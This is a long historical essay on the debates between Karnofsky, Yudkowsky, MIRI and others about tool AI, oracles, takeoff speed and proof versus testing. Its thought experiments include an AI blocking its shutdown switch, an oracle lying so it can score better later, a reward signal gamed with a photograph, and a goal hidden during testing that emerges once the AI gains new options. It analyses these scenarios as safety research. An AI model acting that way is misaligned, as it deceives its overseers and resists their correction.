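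|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | "You will die soon, whatever you do." | The patient gives up, which makes the prediction true. |
| The outcome the program rates best | "This treatment has no side effects." | The claim is false, but it gets the patient to accept the treatment. |
| A happy patient | "Take this drug, and you will feel wonderful." | The patient feels wonderful and still has the disease. |

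The case of accurate beliefs comes from a commenter, Viliam Bur. In his version, the report includes a statement that it is 99.999% reliable, and the program predicts that the patient will despair and commit suicide. The disease is then gone, the cure cost nothing, and the prediction was correct. Yudkowsky was illustrating how much the phrase "show the user a plan" leaves unspecified. He did not say that this or any other particular failure was certain. Later research studies the mathematics of self-fulfilling predictions.

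Another commenter objected to Bur that a tool would normally choose its answer separately from how it presents it. The tool would behave as Bur described only if someone programmed it to score reports by their effects. Karnofsky's design had no such scoring.

Together, the two sides' arguments suggest a tradeoff in how a program reports its results. A fixed reporting format gives the program no motive to mislead, but if the program is a very capable planner, its reports may be as unreadable as Deep Blue's search tree. If the program adapts its reports to its readers, people can follow them, but it is then choosing words for their effect on people, as an agent does. Yudkowsky didn't prove that every design must have one of these problems. He later allowed that someone might build a superhuman planner whose reasoning people could read directly, or one that could translate its reasoning for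 them without modeling what they understand. He thought this would be hard, at the least.

One reader proposed a way around the choice. The program would plan for an imaginary user who always follows its recommendations, then give the real user the same instructions. It would gain nothing by tricking the imaginary user into taking a drug, since it could tell that user to take it. The real user would see the instruction and could refuse. Yudkowsky called the idea ingenious "in a certain sense" but said he would never try to implement it literally. He asked how the program would report its actions and reasons, and whether anyone would check for differences between the imaginary user's world and the real one. Someone else remarked that if the goal was to make the user happy, the easiest instruction would be "be happy".

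Another suggestion was to "hardwire" the AI to be naive about how easily people can be manipulated. Yudkowsky disliked the word, because no line of code has more force than any other. A commenter defended it with the example of a chess program patched to rescue a threatened bishop before doing anything else except protecting the king. Yudkowsky replied that Kasparov would soon notice and exploit the patch. The commenter had expected the program to play worse, and had meant only that it would not rebel against the patch. Yudkowsky thought the two probably agreed. Neither had said how a patch would define manipulation, which is much harder to define than a threatened bishop.

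### Was tool AI an obvious idea?

Karnofsky had complained that the institute published practically nothing on why AGI would have to be an agent. Yudkowsky answered that many people had an "obvious" solution to the dangers of AI, but hardly any of them proposed tool AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted people to merge with machines, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that value a certain kind of complexity in what they sense. The leading AI textbook covered AI risk and Friendly AI in three and a half pages without mentioning tools. Yudkowsky also listed I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and several science fiction writers among people who had thought about the subject without arriving at Karnofsky's answer.

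He also disputed Karnofsky's belief that most software makes suggestions to people. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval. He argued that people notice the software they interact with, but programmers usually leave people out because consulting them takes too much effort or adds too little. The exceptions were mostly in areas where software could not yet work alone, such as theorem provers that rely on a person to suggest the route to a proof.

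These examples weaken Karnofsky's forecast that AGI would naturally arrive as a tool. They have less bearing on whether the institute should have discussed the idea. One commenter named two well-known AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, who thought tool AI was the most likely approach. Yudkowsky himself had written *Dreams of Friendliness* because newcomers kept proposing something similar. Karnofsky accepted in August that the institute could not answer every critique, but thought it reasonable to expect answers to the stronger ones. Whether tool AI was one of those depends on how good the idea is, so the complaint about neglect could not be settled without judging the idea itself.

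### Specialists and the 90% estimate

Yudkowsky argued that specialists were needed to compare the risks. They would have to judge how much safer a program is if it doesn't rewrite itself, how dangerous it is for a program to reason about the thoughts of the person watching it, and exactly what anyone gains by sending plans through a human. He reminded Karnofsky that many donors see no need for an institute that evaluates charities, because they don't know what they are missing. He also doubted that anyone could hand the specialists' job to a "philosophical AI".

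Yudkowsky admitted that he had thought a good deal about the value of human approval and had not made much progress on stating it precisely. This was the most important question for tool AI. He had shown that human approval could fail as a protection, but he had no measure of how often it would work.

Yudkowsky also challenged Karnofsky's estimate that a Friendly AI approved by a hundred experts would still lead to disaster with a probability above 90%. He thought the figure was too low if Karnofsky was imagining a team that relied only on a proof, because most plausible-looking goals would kill everyone even if the machine provably kept them. Safety, in his view, came mostly from proving the right thing. But if Karnofsky had allowed for a great effort to choose the goal and for ways to detect errors, as in CEV, Yudkowsky asked how he could know in advance that all those experts would miss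 something. He argued that human wishes are complicated but finite, since the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. He said he would be "pretty relaxed" about the outcome if he had two hundred years and no penalty for a wrong guess.

Karnofsky worried precisely that a wrong guess would carry a penalty, and a finite problem can still be too hard to solve on the first attempt. One reader noted that Karnofsky didn't need to know of a flaw the experts had overlooked. The experts might find no error and still not be confident that none existed. Other readers thought 90% was too high for the evidence Karnofsky had given. Neither man could derive a number, and Yudkowsky did not offer one of his own.

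### Running AIXI as a tool

Yudkowsky had promised that if anyone gave him a design in exact terms, he would show a neutral judge how its mathematics went wrong. Karnofsky took him up on this in the comments. He did not think AIXI was a promising route to AGI, but it was unusually precise, so he described how a team could use it as a tool if somebody found an efficient approximation. His plan had four stages:

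1. Write a program that uses Hutter's equation to compute the best policy, prints the policy in readable form, and answers questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" from AIXI's own probabilities. Fixed procedures with no utility function do the printing and answering. Nothing in the program can carry out the policy.
2. Run the program and examine the policy. If it looks destructive, change the program, for instance by changing the utility it maximizes, until the policy looks safe and desirable.
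3. Carry out the policy by some means other than AIXI.
4. Repeat the examining and carrying out until the program reliably produces good policies, and only then consider automating more of the process.

Karnofsky claimed that this would be better than developing Friendliness theory before anyone had a working AGI, because the team could learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky replied that the trouble started with AIXI's equation, which scores the system only on its inputs. Reward is one such input. Programmers can replace it with any other function of the inputs, but not with a fact about the outside world. For example, they could have AIXI maximize the number of dry homes that a camera shows, but holding a photograph of dry homes in front of the camera might score as well as building a flood barrier. Hibbard tried to get past this limit by defining utility functions over a learned model.

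Yudkowsky proposed a much simpler test case that was still unsolved. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. He wanted a specification for a machine with unlimited computing power that would try to make gliders without its designers telling it what its universe consists of. A commenter sketched answers for designers who know the rules of their universe, or who at least know that it is a grid of this general kind. The commenter conceded that there is a problem if the designers know only what it is like to see a glider, because the machine can influence what they see.

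Understanding AIXI's reasoning would be no easier than setting its goal. Its predictions combine a vast number of programs, and the designers know only that each one outputs a prediction of the next input. One program might represent the world as atoms, another as quantum fields, and a third as giant moving paperclips. The policy consists only of output signals. Even if AIXI received just one bit of input per cycle, a complete policy for 30 cycles would have to specify an output for about a billion possible histories.

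A program asked "What will be its effect on ___?" must also work out which effects the user cares about. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that frees up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A program that doesn't know music is valuable might not mention that the music would be destroyed. If it listed every changed file, it would have to decide whether to include its own internal files, and if it listed every consequence of any kind, the list would be too long to read. On this argument, the mayor's program would need to know a good deal about what she valued to mention the village in the next valley and leave out millions of other changes.

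A commenter thought Yudkowsky had made AIXI sound harder to inspect than it is. AIXI's models are computer programs, so people could study a sample of the likeliest ones. If they couldn't understand a program, they could reject it and examine the next best. They could also sample the future inputs AIXI predicts. If they fed it all of Wikipedia, it could show them likely future versions under a given policy. This is a real improvement on a list of output signals, but it would show only what people were going to write, so a plan that deceived Wikipedia's editors would look fine.

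Yudkowsky's reply is a good argument against using AIXI. It applies to AIXI the agent as much as to AIXI the tool, since neither can be given a goal that the equation can't express. In his next comment, he explained that he did not mean every design would share AIXI's problems. He also admitted that he did not know how to describe Karnofsky's machine formally.

### Google Maps and the Netflix Prize

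Karnofsky agreed that these problems sounded very hard in the abstract, but observed that programmers solve them all the time. Google Maps, for example, has limited inputs and doesn't think as he does, and he couldn't understand a printout of its calculations. Yet it makes good predictions about real roads, and the map on the screen lets him see what it recommends and why. He argued that developers had consistently chosen to build such interfaces and improve their programs by trying them out, because that was both safer and faster than proving a program safe before running it. He asked why AGI should reverse this pattern.

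Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. He said a better comparison was the program that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. The program blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it recommended a particular film. He added that experienced AI researchers know nobody gets to AI by starting with a route planner and generalizing it step by step.

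Yudkowsky also distrusted arguing by comparison, which he called "reference class tennis". The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, Kurzweil to other technologies that improve exponentially, and Karnofsky to Google Maps, but they had no rule for deciding which comparison was right. Yudkowsky preferred his conversations with Bostrom, who liked oracles more than he did but would discuss how a particular design might work. A reader replied that throwing out all evidence from similar cases is itself a way to win such arguments.

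In the most useful comment on the explanation problem, someone asked who designs the interface. People at Google decided that a line on a map was a good way to show a route. But a general planner would have to answer questions its programmers never considered, so it would have to work out for itself how to present a protein or a flood barrier. The interface would then be part of the intelligent system, so designers couldn't assume it was as harmless as a map.

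Yudkowsky planned to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, and to slow it down so that they could monitor it. He guessed that this might be 30% of the total difficulty and possibly where his plans would fail. He and Karnofsky both wanted people to be able to inspect a machine's reasoning, but they disagreed about whether normal development would make this possible or it would need separate research.

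Karnofsky found it plausible that AGI would need an approach quite different from normal software, but he did not see why the difference favored proof over testing. He also suspected that the Netflix team had good interfaces for understanding its program. He asked the institute for examples of existing algorithms where the tool approach had failed and something closer to proof had been necessary. A reader suggested cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation code. But proofs in cryptography had often missed real attacks, as Wei Dai had warned, and another reader pointed out that NASA tested its code thoroughly in simulation. These examples show that dangerous software needs much more checking before use, which Karnofsky had never denied.

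### Muehlhauser's reply

In July 2012 Muehlhauser answered the rest of Karnofsky's essay in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He agreed that even a carefully designed Friendly AI could go wrong and gave further reasons to worry. The AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its picture of what the world is made of. The best researchers might not be clever enough, or they might prefer an AI that made them "king of the universe". The idea of Friendly AI might be incoherent, since nobody has seen an agent that steadily optimizes the world according to fixed preferences. But he thought that not trying to build a Friendly AI would almost certainly lead to an Unfriendly one.

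For this reason he said that Karnofsky's first objection, about the danger of Friendly AI, "punts" to the second, about tool AI. Friendly AI is a bad bet only if a safer option exists, and he thought Yudkowsky had shown that tool AI was not much safer. Without the second objection, the first amounted to the claim that Friendliness theory could at best reduce the risk, which was already the institute's view.

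Muehlhauser also argued that people have reasons to build agents because agents are powerful. Even if the first six teams are careful and build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed that tools alone would be enough, since Karnofsky wanted to use a tool to help design a safe agent. Muehlhauser agreed that a Friendly AI team might well do this if it found a safe way, so he saw tool AI as another instrument for Friendliness researchers rather than a replacement for them.

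The seventh team could ignore Friendliness theory just as easily, as Karnofsky had pointed out in May. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post still saw an advantage in a Friendly agent that came first and improved rapidly, because it could itself stop the seventh team, while a tool could only advise people on how to do so, perhaps too slowly. That advantage exists only if the first agent really is Friendly, and Karnofsky had put the chance of a bad outcome above 90% even for an agent whose designers believed it was.

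Karnofsky had also objected that the institute's scenario needed too many particular things to happen. Muehlhauser replied that the institute's work did not depend on a hard takeoff. One alternative was what he called a computing overhang, in which the hardware for AGI arrives well before the software. The first working program could then spread from one copy to 10 billion as fast as people can copy files, without any machine improving itself. A Friendly AI team was also not committed to one design. Its job was to develop expertise in how mathematical objects would affect things people value, and to work out which research would still be relevant later.

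He conceded much of the criticism of the institute as an organization. Its arguments were often vague, it had few impressive endorsements and had not tried very hard to get them, and its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. Two former employees had stolen $118,000, but the institute had since won judgments for repayment, and at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly. It had put most of its effort into building a community because, until very recently, it had lacked the money and the recruits for a research team.

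### Three possible missions

Karnofsky replied to both men on 1 August. He thought the argument kept shifting because the institute could have any of three missions:

- **Build a Friendly AGI** with its own team.
- **Develop Friendliness theory**, so that another team could give its AGI a safe utility function without having to find one by experiment.
- **Reduce the risks of AGI** by whatever means work, which could include building one or developing the theory.

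Karnofsky agreed that several of his criticisms lost force if the mission was to reduce risk in general. An institute with that mission can study tools as readily as agents, and it doesn't need any single forecast to be right. But he thought a broad mission called for stronger evidence of the organization's competence, because donors can check a group's progress on a well-defined theory but have to rely on its general record if it promises to do whatever helps. Muehlhauser had pointed to Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, his Harry Potter fan fiction and the Singularity Summit. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough. Wei Dai asked him to describe an organization that would pass his test, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within ten years if donors saved their money for it. Muehlhauser said he was also interested in the answers.

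Karnofsky also rejected the claim that his first objection depended on his second. Even if tools were no safer, he argued, there might be safer approaches that nobody had thought of yet, and later tools might make them possible. An institute that promoted a dangerous approach in the meantime could make matters worse. This is a fair reply to Muehlhauser, whose argument assumes that if tools are unsafe, Friendly AI is the only option. Muehlhauser answered that they were talking past each other. A self-improving agent that maximized CEV was only one approach under consideration, and the institute's experts were there to find the best one. But that answer relies on the institute's broad mission, and therefore on its record, which Karnofsky found too thin.

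On tool AI, Karnofsky wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and that he saw no clear way to resolve the disagreement. He admitted he had made only limited progress in defining a tool more exactly, but he still expected tools to be the faster way to a useful AGI. If they were not, he thought Friendliness theory would have little value anyway, because hurried developers would ignore it.

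## Building it first or building up gradually, 2008 to 2013

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about tools partly because they expected AGI to arrive in different ways. Yudkowsky thought one project might pull far ahead of the others, perhaps overnight, so he wanted a theory of Friendliness ready before that project began. Karnofsky and the economist Robin Hanson expected many groups to improve many systems over a long period.

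### The institute's plan

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) set out three strategies: solve the open problems in Friendly AI theory, attract people and money, and run the organization better. The first included working out what those problems were. A lasting $500,000 rise in donations would pay for two more full-time researchers and a two-week summer program for gifted students. The plan does not commit the institute to building an AGI. In April 2013, MIRI announced that it had cut its activities from three to one, research, and would concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI 2013).

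It published its reasoning the next month, in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). Together with other statements by the institute and its supporters, this gives five planning assumptions:

1. One AI will improve suddenly while the rest of the world stays much as it was. MIRI expected it to become extremely intelligent before it ran out of quick gains, such as better algorithms and bought or stolen computing time.
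2. There will be only one chance to get its goals right. Tallinn had called a hard takeoff a one-way transition, which nobody can correct or reverse.
3. A careful project has to finish first. Careful work takes longer, so a careless project wins by default unless the careful one has some advantage. MIRI thought that bringing together the smartest researchers might matter more than giant supercomputers.
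4. The builders have to design safety in from the ground up. The goal system relies on the rest of the AI, which must therefore meet a higher standard too.
5. The builders need proofs that the goals survive self-modification, since an AI might rewrite itself a billion times.

On this view, partial success would be worth little. MIRI compared a goal system that is 90% right to a telephone number with nine of ten digits right, which does not reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. MIRI also described an alien species that shares almost all human values but is much harder to bore, and so might spend most of its computing power replaying one perfect experience in slightly different colors.

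MIRI's main worry was that nobody knew how to build a self-modifying AI with known, stable goals, not that bad people would build AGI before good people did. A crude AI might improve itself with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps whatever works best. That could start an intelligence explosion without preserving the AI's goals. A Friendly AI would have to be better at rewriting itself, so its builders would have more to do before they could start such an explosion.

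### Would one team pull ahead?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about sudden takeoff in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and some later material.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It keeps the best ones for itself and uses them to make better ones, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often help improve one another, but he counted at most three times in history when this had greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

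Robin Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that would grow rapidly by using its tools to improve one another. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would speed up their own improvement. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small group of AI minds should do better than UberTool.

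Yudkowsky answered that human brains had taken over the world, so it could happen. He thought brains differed from Engelbart's team mostly in how quickly the output of one improvement becomes an input to the next. A computer mouse helps with a small part of an inventor's work, whereas a better method of reasoning could help an AI with every later improvement. Hanson wasn't sure he understood this, and didn't see why AIs would benefit more from their past successes than human teams with tools do.

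Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the factors that determine how far a winner pulls ahead. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins supply the resources for later ones. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need parts from one another. Hanson thought information had come to leak much more easily over time. The first form of life seems to have wiped out all its rivals, but the first farmers and the first industrialists did not get nearly as far ahead of theirs.

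Engelbart's failure is a single case, and his tools did not change the minds of the people using them, which is what Yudkowsky expected an AI to do. Economic history also supplies few cases. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Yudkowsky explained that Hanson had found a series of great changes that each made the economy double faster, and had used them to estimate when the next would come. Karnofsky guessed that the forecast rested on about three data points. Yudkowsky remembered about five and did not believe the forecast either.

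### Waiting for better tools

Karnofsky's third objection in 2012 also depended on gradual progress. Karnofsky and Tallinn record that he had put it to Tallinn the year before. He expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence, a person working with a computer would surpass unaided people before a computer could do so alone. People would therefore probably have new tools for thinking about AGI before they had an AGI, and these tools would make the institute's theory obsolete. Someone with a computer might also gain control of a super-powerful technology first, which would make the theory irrelevant. He compared the institute's research to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn agreed that this scenario was possible, but still put the probability of a hard takeoff this century in double digits.

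Karnofsky returned to the subject on 27 October 2013, when he met Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt to discuss MIRI's strategy. Amodei was then a postdoctoral biophysics researcher at Stanford, and Steinhardt was a computer science graduate student there. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the edited transcript. MIRI (2014) also published a summary of the disagreements after everyone present had approved it.

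At the meeting, Karnofsky accepted that someone would have to solve the philosophical problems behind Friendly AI. He wanted to wait until more advanced AI could help, in effect as a philosopher, because he thought researchers would learn more from experimenting with a real AI than from pure theory. Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast to leave time for this, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build an AI that was both safe and extremely helpful with these problems.

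Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that even a superintelligence has no natural ability to get moral concepts right. An AI that learned which arguments people find convincing could produce persuasive wrong answers. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify what makes an answer to a moral question good, which is about as hard as the problem they wanted the philosopher AI to solve. The objection is weaker when people can check the AI's work. Yudkowsky was willing to use a proof from any source except a hostile superintelligence that could break out of its container.

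In January 2014, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed whether faster progress in general would be safer. Karnofsky thought it would be, assuming that more people work on reducing dangers than on creating them, because the few creating dangers would have less time to succeed by luck. Muehlhauser worried that economic growth would speed up AGI more than Friendly AI, because many people can work on AGI at once, while each step in Friendly AI depends on the one before. Yudkowsky added that societies rarely spend much on prevention until something has gone badly wrong, and that the first big accident is likely to be worse if technology moves faster.

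### A nanny to buy time

In 2011 Goertzel, who had objected to extrapolation in CEV, proposed building a limited AGI, which he called an AI Nanny, to give people time to decide what a more intelligent successor should be like. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would use worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from developing dangerous technology. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence. It would have to hand over control to the successor within 200 years.

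A Nanny AI needs a less ambitious goal than CEV, but its designers still have to define which technologies are dangerous and which ways of stopping them are acceptable. It also has to give up power on schedule, even though Omohundro's argument implies that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep power.

Yudkowsky described a small version of this problem at the October meeting. He wanted a design for an agent that tries to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks, can rewrite itself, and has no reason to remove its shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested that the agent could maximize the height of the stack under a fixed rule that it stops whenever a light in the sky comes on. Yudkowsky pointed out that if such an agent saw someone reaching for the switch, it would put a hand in the way. The rule makes the agent stop after the signal, but does not keep it from preventing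 the signal. Steinhardt agreed, and thought researchers would have to solve several other problems before making progress on this one.

### Can safety come later?

Muehlhauser told the meeting that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI wanted someone to take a harder route, as the makers of autopilot software do, because it doubted that anyone could make such a patchwork safe afterwards. Its plan did not depend on the first AGI being mathematically elegant.

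Amodei asked whether this requirement applied to each of an AI's components. He imagined that Google had built a visual system as good as a person's, using statistical methods whose inner workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put such a module into a Friendly AI, as long as a well-understood algorithm had learned it from data and it only formed beliefs. He was more nervous about modules that choose actions, especially any that decide how the AI rewrites itself, because one error there could permanently change the AI's purpose. He thought a Friendly design could include opaque parts, but that nobody could add Friendliness to a finished system made of such parts.

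Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people do, the later in a project they can apply it. Building safety in from the start needs the least research, but researchers then have to persuade developers much earlier.

### Proof and testing

Steinhardt argued that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, while logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only for the cases it covers. If someone draws 1,000 good balls from a well-mixed barrel, a standard estimate of the chance that the next ball is bad is 1 in 1,002. But 10,000 trials in a simulation do not come from the same barrel as one trial in the real world. An AI that has become far more powerful also has options it did not have in any of its tests.

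His example was an AI whose goal, unknown to its programmers, is to produce smiling faces. A simple version has three actions:

| Action | Available | Happy people | Smiling faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a bad joke | During testing | 0 | 0 |
| Tell a good joke | During testing | 10 | 10 |
| Manufacture tiny smiling faces | Only later | 0 | 1 billion |

During testing, an AI that maximizes happy people and one that maximizes smiling faces both tell the good joke, so no number of such tests can distinguish them. Once the third action becomes available, the AI that maximizes smiling faces switches to it.

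Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei said it had a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smile perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. Steinhardt objected that the world changes all the time, so an AI that relied on such surface features would break down long before it became superintelligent. That is a good reason to expect developers to find many crude errors early, but it doesn't apply to an error that causes no trouble until the AI gains a new power.

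Amodei hoped that most AIs with dangerous goals would also misunderstand the world too badly to do much harm. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can work without being safe, even though it has to work to be safe.

Proof and testing could be used together. Muehlhauser compared Friendly AI to a Mars probe, for which engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add backup hardware. Yudkowsky wanted to prove that an AI's reasoning was sound and would stay sound when it rewrote itself, even though its beliefs would remain uncertain. He did not hope to prove that the AI would behave well in the outside world, because nobody can describe the world completely.

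Readers often thought MIRI was promising certainty, and earlier that month it had published a collection of failed security proofs to reject that idea. According to MIRI, its staff tried not to say "provably Friendly" and thought that formal proofs might cover only the top layer of an early AGI's control system. The misunderstanding had some basis in Yudkowsky's writing, since he had used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008 without explaining it.

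Nobody knew how to produce the proofs Yudkowsky wanted. MIRI's best-known technical problem, the Löbian obstacle, comes from a theorem in mathematical logic, which shows that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that requires proof therefore has trouble approving a successor that relies on the same system. Yudkowsky told the meeting that the problem might have a simple solution, or might never arise in a real AI. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on.

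Researchers still hoped to combine proofs with uncertain knowledge after MIRI's early program. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a proposal for the British research agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) suggested pairing mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world. Such a proof still depends on the model's accuracy.

### Why reality does not correct values

Steinhardt asked why Yudkowsky thought values were more fragile than beliefs. Yudkowsky answered that "with beliefs, reality bites back". If a fault makes an AI believe that things fall upward, its predictions fail, and the healthy parts of the system can detect the mistake. But no prediction fails if a fault changes 10% of its utility function, because an AI that wants paperclips and gets them has no evidence that it should have wanted something else.

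Steinhardt replied that an AI could treat its goal as something to learn, as in Dewey's value learner, so that a wrong goal would be a mistaken belief like any other. Yudkowsky agreed that designers could write a rule for this. He guessed that getting the rule right was 10% of the work, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the AI improved itself. A mistake in the rule itself would still go uncorrected.

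They also disagreed about which concepts an AI would form on its own. Steinhardt thought an AI would need to predict people and so would develop a concept of what they actually want. That concept might be one of a thousand it has about people, with nothing to connect it to the AI's actions. Yudkowsky expected the AI to form a concept of whatever makes people agree, which includes every way of fooling them.

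Yudkowsky's test case was whether Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a persistent vegetative state, was a person. Her family fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Amodei thought an AI would find a natural category here. Yudkowsky thought the answer depended on human values, since an AI could predict what each side would say without deciding who was right. If Steinhardt was correct, designers would not have to write out human values by hand, but they would still have to pick the right concept out of the thousand and make the AI act on it.

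### Learning a goal from a driver

Steinhardt expected companies to work on this problem for their own reasons, because people would want AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down. Researchers already had programs that inferred an expert driver's goals from their driving. The programmers supplied a list of road types, such as smooth, bumpy and slippery, and the program worked out how much the driver disliked each one.

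Suppose a program models a driver's choices by assigning a penalty of 1 to each kilometer of smooth road and b to each kilometer of bumpy road. If the driver takes 5 kilometers of smooth road to avoid 2 kilometers of bumps, then 2b is at least 5, so b is at least 2.5. If the same driver will not take 8 kilometers of smooth road to avoid them, b is at most 4. But the program can only explain the driver's choices with the features on its list, so if the driver was avoiding a school that isn't on the list, the program will still attribute the detour to the bumps.

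Yudkowsky made a similar point about the list, and said he would be very impressed by a program that came up with the idea of slipperiness. As a harder test, he imagined an AI that has never heard of video games watching someone play *Super Mario Bros.* The player jumps on one creature, dodges another and eats a mushroom. The AI would have to form the concept of survival and then realize that all these actions serve it. Steinhardt thought that any capable AI would have to be able to form new concepts, and that the hard part was learning people's goals from indirect evidence. A driver demonstrates the actions the AI will have to take, but people can't demonstrate most of their goals so directly.

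Yudkowsky said he would leave the problem to industry if he saw a gradual commercial path to CEV. He saw none because he expected commercial systems to stay well below human levels of abstraction until a sudden jump. His doubts about learning goals from demonstrations therefore depended partly on his forecast of how AI would develop.

### Could people read its plans?

The meeting also narrowed the old dispute about tools. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might be able to build an oracle with no goals, but thought this would take another 50 years after people knew how to build a Friendly AI. He expected people and AIs to build AGI together, and did not see how an AI without goals could help with its own design. Steinhardt answered that compilers and other programs already help programmers without having goals.

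Yudkowsky also gave a new example of the explanation problem, in which someone asks a planning tool for a facility to help cure malaria and receives a design containing the seed of another AI, labeled as a "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei suggested asking the tool to predict what would happen with and without that part, since the two futures would eventually look very different. Yudkowsky agreed that this could work, unless someone had tried to make the tool safer by preventing it from predicting more than a year ahead.

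Amodei thought the central question was how hard it would be to make an AI's reasoning readable. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because this was easy to do. But he thought researchers usually find a method that works before they try to understand it. He was more hopeful about recent methods than about old neural networks, which he thought had lost out. Steinhardt corrected him, saying that neural networks were "the hottest thing around".

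### A small team or a whole field?

Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard for Yudkowsky and a few people he had trained. He wanted it to become an academic field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant researchers. Muehlhauser said it was quite reasonable to doubt that a nonprofit's team could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI.

Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic about an open field if he could picture how the world might go, within five years, from nobody knowing how to build an AGI to everyone knowing how to build a Friendly AI. Most of the work in building a Friendly AI is building the AI itself, so publishing that work could help a careless team finish first. Karnofsky replied that people had cooperated over dangerous technologies before, sometimes with governments taking control. He and Amodei thought it was relatively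 easy to get people to take useful action on safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

### What the case can do without

The argument that one careful team must win a race depends mostly on the assumption of a sudden, local takeoff. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic about civilization's ability to cope if he expected a series of gradually worsening AI disasters. He also said the work did not have to happen in "MIRI's basement", as long as the project doing it was far more concerned about safety than existing ones.

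Safety research has a purpose even without a takeoff. According to notes MIRI (2014) published of another conversation, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that he would justify it by pointing to badly engineered software and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar argument. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) restated the institute's case in four premises. The first is that people have a general ability to solve problems, and none is a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

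Proofs about self-modification are also unnecessary if people build each new version themselves and understand what they are changing. Designing safety in from the start matters less if Steinhardt was right that better research would let developers add safety later.

The case for Friendly AI depends on the claim that people will eventually give some system so much power that they cannot undo its mistakes, and that earlier tests may fail to reveal a wrong goal. Gradual progress would give people more practice and warnings, but the last step could still differ from all the earlier ones. Karnofsky told the meeting that better tools might make the problem orders of magnitude easier and still leave it almost impossibly hard, and that without those tools the chance of success was basically zero.

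## Oracles, agents and AI services, 2012 to 2019

The 2012 exchange compared two designs, a tool that reports a plan and an agent that carries one out. Over the next seven years, other writers proposed designs between the two and argued about whether people who set out to build a tool would end up with an agent.

### What an oracle might aim for

An oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways to control an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. People can physically isolate an oracle, but someone still has to read its answers, and if it chooses those answers to further a goal, it may have reasons to mislead the reader.

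Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains where such reasons could come from. Suppose an oracle's goal is to get as many answers right as possible over all the questions people will ever ask it. It expects 1,000 questions from the mayor of the river town, and it can answer 60% of hard questions and 99% of simple ones. If she keeps asking hard questions, it expects to get 600 right. If one false answer now would persuade her to ask only simple questions after that, it expects to get about 989 right, so it gives the false answer. Bostrom's remedy was to give the machine one question at a time, have it stop as soon as it has answered, and reset it before the next. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Armstrong and a co-author, describes oracles that score points only when nobody reads the answer.

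Designers might also limit the oracle to certain computers and a stored copy of the internet, but they have to define those limits using their own understanding of the world. Scientists once explained fire by a substance called phlogiston, which turned out not to exist. If the oracle's physics moved as far beyond ours, the limits might refer to things that its physics no longer included. The designers would then depend on the oracle to follow the limits as they had intended them.

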